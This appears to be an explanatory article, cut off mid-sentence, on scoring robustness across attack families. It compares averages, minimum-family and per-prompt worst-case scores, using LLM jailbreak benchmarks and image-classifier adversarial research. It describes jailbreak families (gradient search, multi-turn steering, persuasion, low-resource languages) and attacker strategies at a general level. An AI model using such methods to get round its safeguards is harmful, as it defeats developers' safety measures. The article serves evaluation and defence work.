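# Worst-case and average robustness across attack families: what a minimum score shows and how much weight to give it

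## Attack families, averages and minimums

Developers train AI language models to refuse certain requests, such as a request for help building a phishing site. A jailbreak is an attempt to get the forbidden answer anyway, usually by making the same request in a different form. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), describes a jailbreak as transforming a harmful prompt that the model would normally refuse into a different prompt. The attack succeeds if the response fulfils the intent of the original prompt. Image classifiers have an older, related problem, the adversarial example, which is an input designed to make the classifier give a wrong label.

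Testers in both fields run many attacks against a system and summarize the results in one or two figures. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test from an industry consortium, reports that 11.08% of responses to plain harmful requests were unsafe, compared with 18.65% under jailbreak attacks, across all the systems and attacks it covers. Such a figure doesn't show whether every attack worked some of the time or one worked nearly every time. This matters because an attacker with one reliable method doesn't need the others.

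An attack family is a group of attacks that work in a similar way. Xu and colleagues sort jailbreaks into seven families. In four of them, attackers search for effective inputs using signals from inside the model, make small surface edits to the text, have a second language model write and refine the prompts, or steer a conversation over several turns. In the other three, attackers exploit weak spots of a particular model (such as its handling of less common languages), use persuasion and framing devised by people, or vary a stock of ready-made prompts.

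There is no standard way to sort attacks into families. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) uses five groups for single-message attacks alone. Its results also show why testers use families. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, three attacks that rely on a fictional persona failed on all 100 harmful requests, while one attack that disguises the request succeeded on 98, so an average over the two groups would describe neither.

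### What counts as a success

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the forbidden output or error, and the resistance rate is one minus that share. Both definitions leave open what counts as an attempt. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name is misleading because published rates generally count the harmful requests on which the attacker succeeded, and papers differ in how many tries they allow per request. A tester can therefore raise the rate by trying more often. If each try has a 1% chance of success, 392 tries give a 98% chance of at least one success. One study compared a method that had 392 tries per request with a rival method that had one.

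Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat without a jailbreak. They sampled 50 responses to each request with the randomness of the output turned up, and succeeded on 83% of the requests. The earlier study that supplied the requests had reported 31% for the same model with one try per request.

When attack families are allowed different numbers of queries, part of any gap between their scores may come from that difference. Luo and Han allowed 5 queries per request for persona attacks, 36 for disguises and 80 for prompts written by another model. Plain requests to Vicuna, an older open model, succeeded on 58% of the goals with 5 queries and on 98% with 80. Luo and Han report the plain-request rate at each budget, so readers can allow for this effect. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that changing the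 number and arrangement of attempts was enough to reverse the ranking of two attacks. The formulas and examples below assume one attempt per prompt for each family.

Somebody also has to decide whether each attempt succeeded. That is the judge: a person, a language model, or sometimes a simple program that looks for keywords. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for what a faulty judge does to the result. Let α be the true attack success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that the judge wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate will then be, on average,

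TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and a judge correctly classifies 80% of each system's responses. If the judge undercounts successful attacks on the first system and overcounts them on the second, the measured success rates can be 46% and 60%, even though the true rates are the same.

Judges can also score one attack family less accurately than another. This especially affects reports of the lowest family result, since the lowest family may simply be the one the judge scores least accurately. In an extreme case from Nguyen and colleagues, attacks in low-resource languages (those with little text for a model to learn from) had a mean success rate of 96.0% under keyword matching and 2.7% when a language model was the judge. The corresponding resistance scores are 4% and 97.3%, so the same family could look like the system's obvious weak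 point or like no concern at all, depending on the judge.

The resistance rate equals the refusal rate only when every safe response is a refusal, which is often not the case. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) labels each response as a refusal, safe compliance (the model helps, without harm) or unsafe compliance, and counts the first two as safe output.

Many of a model's responses can be neither refusals nor harmful. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), direct harmful requests to the model GPT-6-Luna succeeded 2.7% of the time on average, yet the model explicitly refused only 46.0% of them. Its resistance rate, 97.3%, was more than double its refusal rate. For DrugAgent, a scientific agent running on the same model, the success rate was 1.3% and the refusal rate was 8.7%. The content of the other responses is unknown because different evaluators produced the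 two measures and the refusal count relied on keywords. Some of those responses may have been useful and harmless, and others evasive.

Developers now aim for safe answers that aren't refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes an OpenAI training method that targets the safety of the output, whether or not the model refuses. In human ratings, a model trained this way gave 33% fewer clearly unsafe responses than a comparable model trained to refuse. A tester who scored by refusals could easily give the safer model a lower score.

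Xu and colleagues warn that a trivial defence can pass as robust by always returning safe-looking but uninformative text. A resistance rate therefore needs to be reported with a rate of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), and a high score on any of the measures below means little until someone has checked for over-refusal.

### Four scores from one set of results

Suppose a tester runs k attack families. Write n₁, …, nₖ for the number of attempts in each family and r₁, …, rₖ for the resistance rates. Three scores follow at once:

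- pooled average = (n₁r₁ + … + nₖrₖ) / (n₁ + … + nₖ)
- family average = (r₁ + … + rₖ) / k
- minimum-family score = min(r₁, …, rₖ)

The pooled average is the resistance rate over all attempts, so families with more prompts count for more. The family average weights each family equally. The minimum-family score is the resistance rate of the weakest family, which equals one minus the highest attack success rate of any family.

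The fourth score needs the individual results, with every family run on the same n prompts. Write xᵢⱼ = 1 if the system resists family j on prompt i, and xᵢⱼ = 0 if it doesn't. Then

per-prompt worst case = (1/n) × Σᵢ min(xᵢ₁, …, xᵢₖ)

A prompt adds 1 to the sum only if the system resists every attack family on it, so the score is the share of prompts on which no family succeeds.

On a common set of prompts the scores always come in the same order:

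per-prompt worst case ≤ minimum-family score ≤ either average

To see why, fix a prompt i. The smallest of xᵢ₁, …, xᵢₖ can't be larger than xᵢⱼ, whichever family j is. Averaging over the prompts gives a per-prompt worst case no larger than rⱼ. That holds for every family, hence for the weakest one, which proves the first inequality. For the second, both averages are weighted means of r₁, …, rₖ with weights that add up to one. Every rⱼ is at least as large as the minimum, so a weighted mean of them is too. Only the first step needs the common prompts. (With common prompts and one attempt on each, all families have the same size and the two averages coincide. They part company when the sizes differ.)

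Research on image classifiers has used versions of these scores for years. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) define an average error over several kinds of attack and an error against an adversary who picks the worst attack for each input. They note that the average error never exceeds the per-input error, and they do not consider the average the most appropriate measure for security. "Worst case" in that literature usually means the per-input error, which can be much higher than the error under the worst single family.

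The per-prompt worst case can be much lower than the minimum-family score. *New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives the limiting case, in which each of n attacks breaks exactly one of n examples, a different one each time. The minimum-family score is then 1 − 1/n, while the per-prompt worst case is zero. With 100 examples, the scores are 99% and 0%.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) also recommend the per-example figure, which counts an input as robust only if it withstands every attack. But they observe that in practice the score under the strongest single attack is often very close to it. Their experience is with image classifiers, where one strong attack may break nearly everything that the weaker ones break. Jailbreak families that work in quite different ways may overlap less.

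### Two defences and five families

The following numbers are invented, and they show how far the choice of score can change a verdict. Each cell holds a resistance rate.

| | Family 1 | Family 2 | Family 3 | Family 4 | Family 5 | Family average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 99% | 99% | 98% | 97% | 20% | 82.6% | 20% |
| Defence B | 80% | 78% | 82% | 79% | 76% | 79.0% | 76% |

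Defence A wins on the family average by 3.6 points. Defence B wins on the minimum by 56.

The tester might instead use 200 prompts for each of the first four families and 50 for the fifth, perhaps because attacks of the fifth kind take longer to run. Defence A would then resist 198 + 198 + 196 + 194 + 10 = 796 of the 850 attempts, a pooled average of 93.6%, and Defence B would resist 676, or 79.5%. A's lead grows from 3.6 points to 14, although neither defence has changed, because family 5, where A is weak, now has a weight of 50 in 850, about 6%, rather than the 20% it had in the family average.

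*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) covers four attack families and three Anthropic models, but only two of the families ran at full scale against all three models. The study pools results from only those two families, with attack success rates of 2.72% for Fable 5, 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1. Pooling all four would have mixed differences between the models with differences between the tests they were given.

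The family average also has a weakness, because it depends on how the tester groups attacks. Splitting family 5 into two families, each with 20% resistance, lowers A's family average from 82.6% to 72.2%, while splitting family 1 instead raises it to 85.3%. The minimum stays at 20% either way. Carlini and colleagues warn against applying many nearly identical attacks. Besides wasting effort, this practice can distort a family average, since a developer could raise the score by adding variants of attacks that already fail as separate families.

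The table doesn't contain enough information to give the per-prompt worst case. It depends on whether the families break the same prompts or different ones. Suppose all five families run on the same prompts and that failures are independent across families, so that a break by one makes a break by another neither more nor less likely. The resistance rates then multiply:

- Defence A: 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.20 ≈ 0.19
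- Defence B: 0.80 × 0.78 × 0.82 × 0.79 × 0.76 ≈ 0.31

B still leads, but by 12 points instead of 56. Five moderate weaknesses add up when an attacker can try all of them.

Independence is only an assumption, and B's per-prompt worst case depends heavily on it. Defence A's failure rates sum to 87%, so at least 13% of prompts survive even if no two families break the same one. At most 20% can survive, because that is A's minimum score. Defence B's failure rates sum to 105%, so its per-prompt worst case could be anywhere from zero, which is below A's, if the breaks overlap as little as possible, to 76% if they overlap as much as possible. Some requests are probably harder to protect than others whatever the family, so the breaks probably overlap more than independence implies, which would put B above 31%. A tester who publishes only the five family rates leaves out the per-prompt results needed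 to calculate the actual figure.

### Which attacker each score describes

Goodfellow's way of choosing among these scores is to ask what the attacker does. Someone who picks a family at random succeeds at a rate of one minus the family average. Someone who has found out which family works best, and uses it every time, succeeds at one minus the minimum. The per-prompt worst case belongs to an attacker who tries every family on every prompt and keeps whatever gets through. For the two invented defences the attack success rates are:

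| Attacker | Against A | Against B |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a family at random | 17.4% | 21.0% |
| Knows the weakest family | 80% | 24% |
| Tries every family on every prompt (failures independent) | 81% | 69% |

Against A, trying everything gains the attacker about one point over knowing the weak spot. Against B it nearly triples the success rate.

Goodfellow argues that attackers will use the most effective attack they have, so a long table of mostly ineffective attacks gives a false sense of strength. He wants the per-example figure reported instead of the figure for the single worst attack. In *Position*, Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) also argue that worst-case measures are more realistic for security-critical applications, because an attacker would likely keep exploiting any vulnerability. This seems right for systems that face determined attackers.

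The average is still useful when a service faces mostly casual attackers whose attempts are spread across the attack families in known proportions. An average weighted by those proportions gives the share of attempts the service will resist. The pooled average gives this share only if the prompt counts happen to match the proportions, and prompt counts usually depend more on the cost of running a test.

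The attacker who tries everything needs some resources too. Goodfellow notes that the attacker may not be able to see the system's output, may have little time, or may lose the account after too many suspicious attempts. A model that answers with some randomness can also fail once and then resist the same attack on the next try. Someone with a private copy of the model avoids most of these limits because the defender can't see the trial and error. So the minimum may better describe a closely monitored service, while the per-prompt worst case may better describe a model that anybody can download.

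### Narrow defences and missing families

Defence A looks like a narrow defence, one whose gains fall mostly in the attack families its developer built or trained it against. Suppose the undefended system resisted 20% of the attacks in each of the five families, and the developer then trained it on the first four. The family average rises from 20% to 82.6%, but the minimum stays at 20%.

The case for scoring by the minimum is that a developer can raise an average by addressing known attacks one at a time while leaving an attacker's best option intact, whereas the minimum rises only when the weakest family improves. Carlini and colleagues write that robustness against attack is a negative goal, because the defender has to show that no attack gets through, and that success against four kinds of attack is no evidence about a fifth. Goodfellow says that a defence does badly if it does badly against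 even one kind of attack it is meant to withstand.

Defence A is still useful, because an attacker who knows only the first four families will almost always fail. The minimum does not reflect this. It puts A level with a system that resists 20% of attacks in every family, though few people would consider the two equally robust. Mixed scores combine an average with the minimum in an attempt to reflect both typical and worst-case performance. The minimum is also noisier than the average, since it rests on the results of a single family.

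A more basic limit is that the minimum covers only the families on the tester's list. Without family 5, Defence A's minimum in the example rises from 20% to 97% and Defence B's from 76% to 78%, so the narrow defence scores higher on the measure that was supposed to expose it. The minimum can expose a narrow defence only if the list includes something the developer didn't prepare for. This is why Carlini and colleagues tell evaluators not to rely only on the attacks that the developer used in training, and why a tester may use a held-out family, which the defender never sees and which is used only for scoring.

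A list of attack families can also include too few settings within each family, and a family that looks strong at one setting may be the weakest on the list at another. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) observes that most jailbreak methods have several adjustable settings, that success varies substantially with them, and that papers often report only a few. It proposes reporting how far the best setting's success rate exceeds the mean across all tested settings, along with the share of prompts for which at least one setting succeeds. One minus that share is the worst-case robustness score when the worst setting is chosen separately for each prompt.

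Attackers can also combine families. Tramèr and Boneh prove, for a simple linear image classifier, that an adversary who blends pixel noise with a small rotation or shift does more damage than one who chooses between the two for each image. Even the per-prompt worst case overstates robustness against an attacker who combines families in this way.

Even a complete list of attacks becomes incomplete as new ones appear. Dai and colleagues distinguish attacks that a defender knows about from those it hasn't foreseen, and they doubt that any single model can withstand all current and future types. They want developers to plan for this, and to judge a defence partly by how quickly its owner can update it when a new kind of attack appears.

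## Image classifiers tested against many attacks

In 2017, Google Brain ran a contest between attacks on image classifiers and defences against them at the machine-learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS). *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules and results. Teams submitted 107 defences, 91 non-targeted attacks, which succeed if the classifier gives any wrong label, and 65 targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong label. In the final round, the organisers ran the attacks against the defences on 5,000 images that they had kept secret.

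The organisers had rival teams write the attacks because a defence can do well on the attacks its own author picks and then fail against one the author didn't anticipate. Everyone had the same final deadline, so defenders couldn't train on the final attacks, and attackers couldn't query the defences. An attack could change each pixel value by at most 4, 8, 12 or 16 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, depending on the batch of images.

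The ranking used an average. Let A be the set of attacks, N the number of images, Iₖ the k-th image and yₖ its true label. The square bracket equals 1 if defence d gives the attacked image its true label and 0 if it doesn't:

average score of d = (1 / (|A| × N)) × Σₐ Σₖ [d(a(Iₖ)) = yₖ]

After the competition the organisers also computed the accuracy of each defence against each attack and took the lowest:

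worst score of d = (1/N) × minₐ Σₖ [d(a(Iₖ)) = yₖ]

If each submitted attack counts as its own family, these are the family average and the minimum-family score, with accuracy instead of the resistance rate.

| Rank | Defence | Average score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% |
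| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Organisers' best baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The winning defence, from the TSAIL team at Tsinghua University, classified 95.3% of attacked images correctly on average, but only 11.8% under the attack that worked best against it. Moraes's entry, which ranked 24th, had the highest worst-case score of any defence, at 53.6%. Its average was 8 points lower than the winner's and its worst-case score was 42 points higher, so giving the worst-case score even a modest weight would have reversed their order.

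TSAIL's defence misclassified 4,408 of the 5,000 images from its most damaging attack, but this barely lowered its average because the score covered so many attacks. The organisers left out any attacks that crashed or ran out of time. The raw scores imply that 145 of the 156 counted, which gives each a weight of 0.7%. The most damaging attack caused 13% of TSAIL's errors, but leaving it out would raise the average only from 95.3% to 95.9%. TSAIL led the runner-up by 3 points, so no result against a single attack could have moved it out of first place.

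The average also depended on which attacks entrants submitted. Kurakin and colleagues describe targeted attacks as much weaker than non-targeted ones, and 65 of the submitted attacks were targeted. Weak attacks like these raise the average without changing the minimum.

No single non-targeted attack was the strongest against every defence. No worst score exceeded 53.6%, so every defence faced at least one attack that fooled it on 46.4% of the images or more. But for each non-targeted attack, there was at least one defence that it fooled on no more than 34.1% of the images. Different defences must therefore have been most vulnerable to different attacks.

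Kurakin and colleagues suggest that a model can have high average accuracy and still be vulnerable to an adversary who finds the right examples. Their worst scores probably understate the danger because the attackers had no access to the defences. The organisers note that defences that clean up the image, as the winner's did, have failed against attackers who know about them and can see inside the model. The worst score is also based on a single attack applied to all 5,000 images, so it could be lower still if the most damaging attack were chosen for each image.

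### The winning denoiser

*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) describes TSAIL's entry, which passes each image through a denoiser before an ordinary classifier. The denoiser is a neural network trained to remove the attacker's changes. The team first trained denoisers to bring each attacked image as close as possible to the original, pixel by pixel. This removed much of the noise but did little for accuracy, because the classifier's later layers amplified what was left. In one test with large perturbations, accuracy was 13.8% with the pixel-based denoiser and 14.4% with no defence.

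The team then trained the denoiser instead to make the classifier respond to the cleaned image as it would to the original, even if the pixels differed. Accuracy in the same test rose to between 67% and 73%, depending on which part of the classifier's response the denoiser had to match. The attacks in this test targeted the classifier alone and were not adapted to the denoiser.

For the competition, Liao and colleagues collected 14 kinds of attack, all at the largest permitted perturbation size. Most of these targeted several models at once and were iterative, meaning that they built up a perturbation in many small steps. The team trained one denoiser for each of four existing classifiers and averaged the classifiers' outputs. They write that how well the method works depends on how representative the training attacks are, and that adding other kinds of attack would probably improve it.

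The scores are consistent with the winner being a narrow defence that failed against an unfamiliar attack, but they don't prove it. The results table doesn't name the attack behind the 11.8% score, so a reader can't compare that attack with the 14 in the training set. It could have been a stronger version of a familiar method, or it could have exploited a weakness that the four classifiers shared. It didn't defeat every entry equally, because it fooled Moraes's entry on at most 46.4% of the images. To establish the cause, someone would have to add similar attacks to the training set, retrain the denoisers, and see whether accuracy against that attack rises. Even if it did, the overall worst score might not rise much, because another attack could become the most damaging.

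### Training against several kinds of perturbation

All the attacks in the competition obeyed an L∞ limit, which caps the change to each pixel value. L1 and L2 limits are also common in the literature. An L1 limit caps the sum of all the changes, so an attacker can alter a few pixels heavily. An L2 limit caps the square root of the sum of squared changes and falls between the other two. Small rotations and shifts of the whole image are another type of perturbation. Each type can serve as an attack family.

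The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the training images and teaches the classifier to label the attacked versions correctly. It tends to work against the type of perturbation used in training but may do nothing against others. Tramèr and Boneh trained a classifier for handwritten digits (the MNIST data set) on L2 attacks alone. It labelled 71.8% of images correctly under L2 attacks, 68.0% under L1 and 0.4% under L∞. A reader who saw only the average of the three scores, 46.7%, would have little reason to suspect that L∞ attacks almost always succeeded.

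A developer who wants to cover n types at once has to combine them into one training loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Write ℓᵢ(x) for the classifier's loss on image x after the most damaging change of type i that the training attack can find. Tramèr and Boneh propose two combinations:

- average loss = (ℓ₁(x) + … + ℓₙ(x)) / n
- worst-case loss = max(ℓ₁(x), …, ℓₙ(x))

With the average loss, the classifier learns from all n attacked versions of each image, while with the worst-case loss it learns only from the version with the highest loss. If the losses on an image are 0.2, 0.3 and 2.5, reducing the 0.3 to zero lowers the average loss as much as reducing the 2.5 to 2.2, but only the second change lowers the worst-case loss.

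The worst-case loss picks the perturbation type separately for each image. Its counterpart among the scores is therefore the per-prompt worst case, with images in place of prompts, and not the minimum-family score. (Training on whichever family is worst over the whole data set is a different method, which comes from work on worst-group accuracy.)

Tramèr and Boneh prove that, in a simple artificial setting, one classifier can't resist several types of attack as well as a specialised classifier resists each type. Every example has a label of +1 or −1, both equally likely. One strong feature usually agrees with the label, and many weak features are each slightly correlated with it. An L∞ attack can shift all the weak features slightly, so that together they indicate the opposite class, without changing the strong feature. An L1 attack can use all of its allowed change to reverse the strong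 feature, without changing the weak ones.

Now let a be the probability that the classifier answers +1 when the strong feature points to +1 and the weak ones to −1, and let b be the probability that it answers +1 in the opposite case. The two attacks produce exactly these mixed examples, so

- accuracy under the L∞ attack = ½ × (1 + a − b)
- accuracy under the L1 attack = ½ × (1 + b − a)

The two accuracies add up to 1 for any classifier. Its average accuracy over the two types of attack is at most 50%, which it could also get by always answering +1. Relying on the strong feature protects the classifier against one attack but exposes it to the other. Tramèr and Boneh warn that their artificial data are much simpler than real images, and that such results don't necessarily mean the problem is unavoidable in practice.

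In their experiments with real images, training against both attack types also lowered accuracy against each, but by much less. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with L∞ and L1 attacks. Specialists reached 71.0% against L∞ and 66.2% against L1. A classifier trained with the worst-case loss reached 65.7% and 62.5%, and one trained with the average loss reached 64.1% and 60.8%, so both scored about 4 to 7 points below the specialists. But the classifier trained with the worst-case loss withstood both types on 61.1% of images, compared with 53.1% for the L1 specialist and 16.4% for the L∞ specialist.

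That 61.1% is close to the classifier's 62.5% accuracy against the attack type it handles least well. If failures were independent, the result would have been about 41%, so the failures overlap heavily. Tramèr and Boneh infer that most images are robust either to every attack type or to none, and that some images are inherently easier to protect. Carlini and colleagues have had similar experience with image classifiers.

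Results were worse on handwritten digits. Specialist classifiers reached 91.1% accuracy against L∞ attacks, 78.5% against L1 and 71.8% against L2, so if there were no trade-off between the three, a single classifier could have withstood all of them on up to 71.8% of images. The classifier trained with the worst-case loss did so on 52.4%. Part of the shortfall came from gradient masking. Many attacks follow the gradient, which indicates how small changes to the image affect the classifier's error. Training had made the gradient useless for L1 and L2 attacks without making the classifier robust to them. Its accuracy was 75.7% under the gradient-based L2 attack used in training, but 59.7% under an attack that ignores gradients. Testing with only the gradient-based attack would have overstated L2 accuracy by at least 16 points.

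Tramèr and Boneh also tested blended attacks on classifiers trained on both L∞ noise and rotations or shifts. When the attacker could blend the two, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6% on the digits and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Blending L∞ and L1 changes on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

### Does a worst-case loss give a better worst case?

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, found that both losses gave unreliable results. Training with either loss attacks each image once per perturbation type, without taking the other types into account. Maini and colleagues replaced these separate attacks with a single one, multi steepest descent (MSD). Each step of MSD tries a small change of each type and keeps the one that increases the classifier's loss the most, so the attack can switch between types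 from one step to the next.

They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them with a broad set of attacks of all three types. The last column of the table below shows the share of images on which the classifier withstood every attack.

| Training | No attack | L∞ | L2 | L1 | All attacks, per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| L2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
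| L1 only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Worst-case loss | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Average loss | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

The classifier trained with the worst-case loss scored 34.9% in the worst case, lower than the 40.6% for the one trained with the average loss. On handwritten digits the worst-case loss did better than the average loss, 42.1% against 34.9%, and MSD reached 58.4%. Choosing a loss that matches the score is evidently not enough, because training may not get close to the lowest value of that loss. In the authors' experience, both losses often gave good protection against some types of attack and little against another.

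Tuning also mattered a great deal. Maini and colleagues tried many training settings on the digits, and the worst-case loss passed 40% in only about a tenth of them, while MSD passed 50% in about two fifths. They also adjusted the training attacks by hand to get the best results from the two older methods, so the comparison isn't biased against them.

The accuracy lost by covering three attack types varies between the data sets. On CIFAR-10, the MSD classifier scored less than 3 points below the L∞ specialist on L∞ attacks, and it beat the L2 specialist on L2 attacks. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 9 points below the L2 specialist's. On the digits, nearly all the loss was on L∞ attacks, where it scored 62.7% and the specialist scored 90.3%. It was within about 5 points of the other two specialists on their own attack types.

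These percentages also depend on how thorough the test is. In a test modelled on Tramèr and Boneh's, Maini and colleagues' digit classifier withstood all attacks on 65.2% of images. In their own test, which included more attacks and restarted most of them ten times from different starting points, the same classifier scored 58.4%. Restarts alone typically lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points.

### Several attacks of one type

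The L1 specialist in the table scored only 7.9% on its own perturbation type. It scored 69.1% against the L1 attack it had trained on, but 8.4% against another L1 attack, which doesn't use gradients. The defence was narrow even within a single attack family, and a tester who ran only the training attack would have reported that the classifier was robust.

AutoAttack, a test package that Croce and Hein released in 2020, runs four attacks of one perturbation type and counts a model as robust on an image only if all four fail. Three of the attacks use the model's internals, and the fourth uses only its outputs. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank defences against L∞ and L2 attacks in separate lists. A high position on the L∞ list does not show that a defence resists L1 attacks, colour changes or rotations.

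### MultiRobustBench

The year before *Position*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, presented a leaderboard that covers many perturbation types together. It tests classifiers for CIFAR-10 against nine types of attack:

- L1, L2 and L∞ changes to the pixels
- shifts in colour
- small displacements of individual pixels
- elastic distortions, which displace pixels in a smoother pattern
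- two kinds of change to the compressed (JPEG) form of the image
- changes that stay small on a measure designed to approximate human perception

Each attack type is tested at 20 strengths, for a total of 180 attacks. Running them all on 16 defended models takes 2,880 evaluations. To save time, the L1, L2 and L∞ tests use only two of AutoAttack's four attacks.

Six of the models had trained on either L2 or L∞ attacks by standard methods. Five had trained on L1, L2 and L∞ together, including one with the average loss, one with the worst-case loss and one with MSD. Of the remaining five, three added a technique meant to help with unfamiliar attacks, one used the perceptual measure, and one trained without any attacked images. No model had trained on all nine attack families, so each was tested on some it hadn't trained on. The two models trained on the perceptual measure had covered the largest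 share of the attacks in training, 11.6%.

Raw accuracies are awkward to combine over such a list. Some attacks are so strong that even a specialist gets few images right, and then every model has a low minimum and the minimum can't distinguish between them. Dai and colleagues therefore compare each model with the best accuracy that any model can achieve on each attack. For an attack P, write acc(P) for the model's accuracy and acc*(P) for this best achievable accuracy. The competitiveness ratio comes in two versions:

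- average ratio = 100 × the mean of acc(P) / acc*(P) over all attacks
- worst ratio = 100 × the smallest acc(P) / acc*(P) over all attacks

Suppose a model scores 30% against each of two attacks. If the best achievable accuracies are 60% and 33%, its ratios are 50% and 91%. The raw scores are equal, but the ratios show that the model is weaker against the first attack, where much better protection is possible.

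The true value of acc*(P) is unknown, so Dai and colleagues estimate it by training a fairly small network directly on attack P three times and averaging the three accuracies. A larger network can do better than this reference, so a ratio can exceed 100. They also include the no-attack case in the list.

The model with the highest average ratio, 67.76, was trained on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together, with additional training images, and got 88.9% of unaltered images right. The highest worst ratio was 3.30. Since acc*(P) can't exceed 100%, the model with that ratio got at most 3.3% of images right under its worst attack. Guessing at random among ten classes would get 10% right, so all 16 models did worse than guessing against at least one of the 180 attacks.

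The three models with the highest worst ratios ranked fourth, fifth and sixth on the average ratio, and they had the lowest accuracy on unaltered images, around 72%. This is weak evidence of a trade-off between ordinary accuracy and worst-case robustness, because their worst ratios (3.30, 3.04 and 2.47) are all close to zero. Dai and colleagues also divided each model's lowest accuracy by the lowest reference accuracy, and the same three models ranked highest, in reverse order.

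The worst ratio is a very severe measure. The attacks are far stronger than those the models trained against. The L2 attacks, for instance, reach a size of 2.5, while the L2-trained models trained against attacks of size 0.5. The ratio also compares each model with a network trained on exactly the attack in question, at exactly that strength. There are 180 of these specialist networks, and no single model could copy them all. Tramèr and Boneh's results suggest that even two may be hard to match at once. A worst ratio of 100 may therefore be out of reach for any model. A score of 3 is still poor, but part of its distance from 100 may reflect a real conflict between attacks rather than poor design.

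A third measure, the stability constant, captures sudden drops in accuracy. It is the largest change in accuracy, relative to the change in difficulty, between an attack the model trained on and others of almost the same difficulty. Lower values are better. Among the models trained on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together, the constant was 1,803 for MSD, 2,145 for the worst-case loss and 2,502 for the average loss. The average loss gives the least weight to the most damaging attack type, and the model trained with it also failed most abruptly, but this compares only one model per method.

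Attacks that displace pixels were generally the hardest to resist. Averaged over the 20 strengths, the highest ratio any model reached was 38.48 for elastic distortions and 50.35 for small displacements of individual pixels. None of the three models with the highest overall averages reached either figure. Those three had trained only on L1, L2 or L∞ attacks, which change pixel values without moving pixels.

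Dai and colleagues then trained more models to see what improves robustness. Longer training generally raised the average ratio, and so did additional training images, so a developer who watched only the average would have counted both as improvements. But the worst ratio fell with longer training. An untrained network guesses at random, so it gets about 10% right even under the worst attack, and training then makes it more vulnerable to that attack. With additional images, the worst ratio stayed about the same for models trained on the perceptual measure or on L∞ attacks, fell for models trained on L2 attacks, and rose for models trained on L1, L2 and L∞ together.

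Elastic distortions caused the decline during longer training in the models trained on the perceptual measure. To address this, Dai and colleagues added elastic distortions to the training set and used the worst-case loss over both types, but the worst ratios changed during training much as they had before.

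## Worst-group accuracy and the noise in a minimum

Image classifiers also fail on certain kinds of unaltered photographs. Researchers who study these failures divide the test images into groups, measure the accuracy on each group and report the lowest figure, called worst-group accuracy. It is the same as the minimum-family score, but with groups of images in place of attack families.

### Waterbirds

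In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied one cause of such failures with a data set they built, Waterbirds, by pasting birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds. A classifier has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land, so a classifier can do well by using the background instead of the bird. Researchers call a misleading clue like this a spurious correlation.

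Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images, or 1.2%. A classifier could get all 56 wrong and still classify 98.8% of the training images correctly.

Sagawa and colleagues first trained a standard network by minimising the average loss over all training images. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. They found similar gaps on two other tasks. The first was classifying hair colour in celebrity photographs (CelebA), where blond men are the rarest group. Average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. The second was deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (MultiNLI). Contradictions in the training data often contain words like "never", so the language model makes mistakes when these words appear in pairs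 that aren't contradictions. Its average accuracy was 82.5% and its worst-group accuracy was 65.7%.

### Training for the worst group

The group-robust method in the paper is group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. Write L₁, …, Lₘ for the model's average loss on each of m groups. Ordinary training minimises the mean of these losses weighted by group size, so a group with 1.2% of the images has almost no influence. Group DRO minimises

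max(L₁, …, Lₘ)

If the groups could appear in any proportions q₁, …, qₘ after training, the expected loss would be q₁L₁ + … + qₘLₘ, which is highest when every example comes from the group with the largest loss. Minimising the largest group loss therefore minimises the expected loss under the worst possible mix of groups. This maximum is taken over whole groups, whereas the worst-case loss over perturbation types takes a maximum for each image.

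The training algorithm keeps a weight for each group, and the weights add up to one. Each step has three parts:

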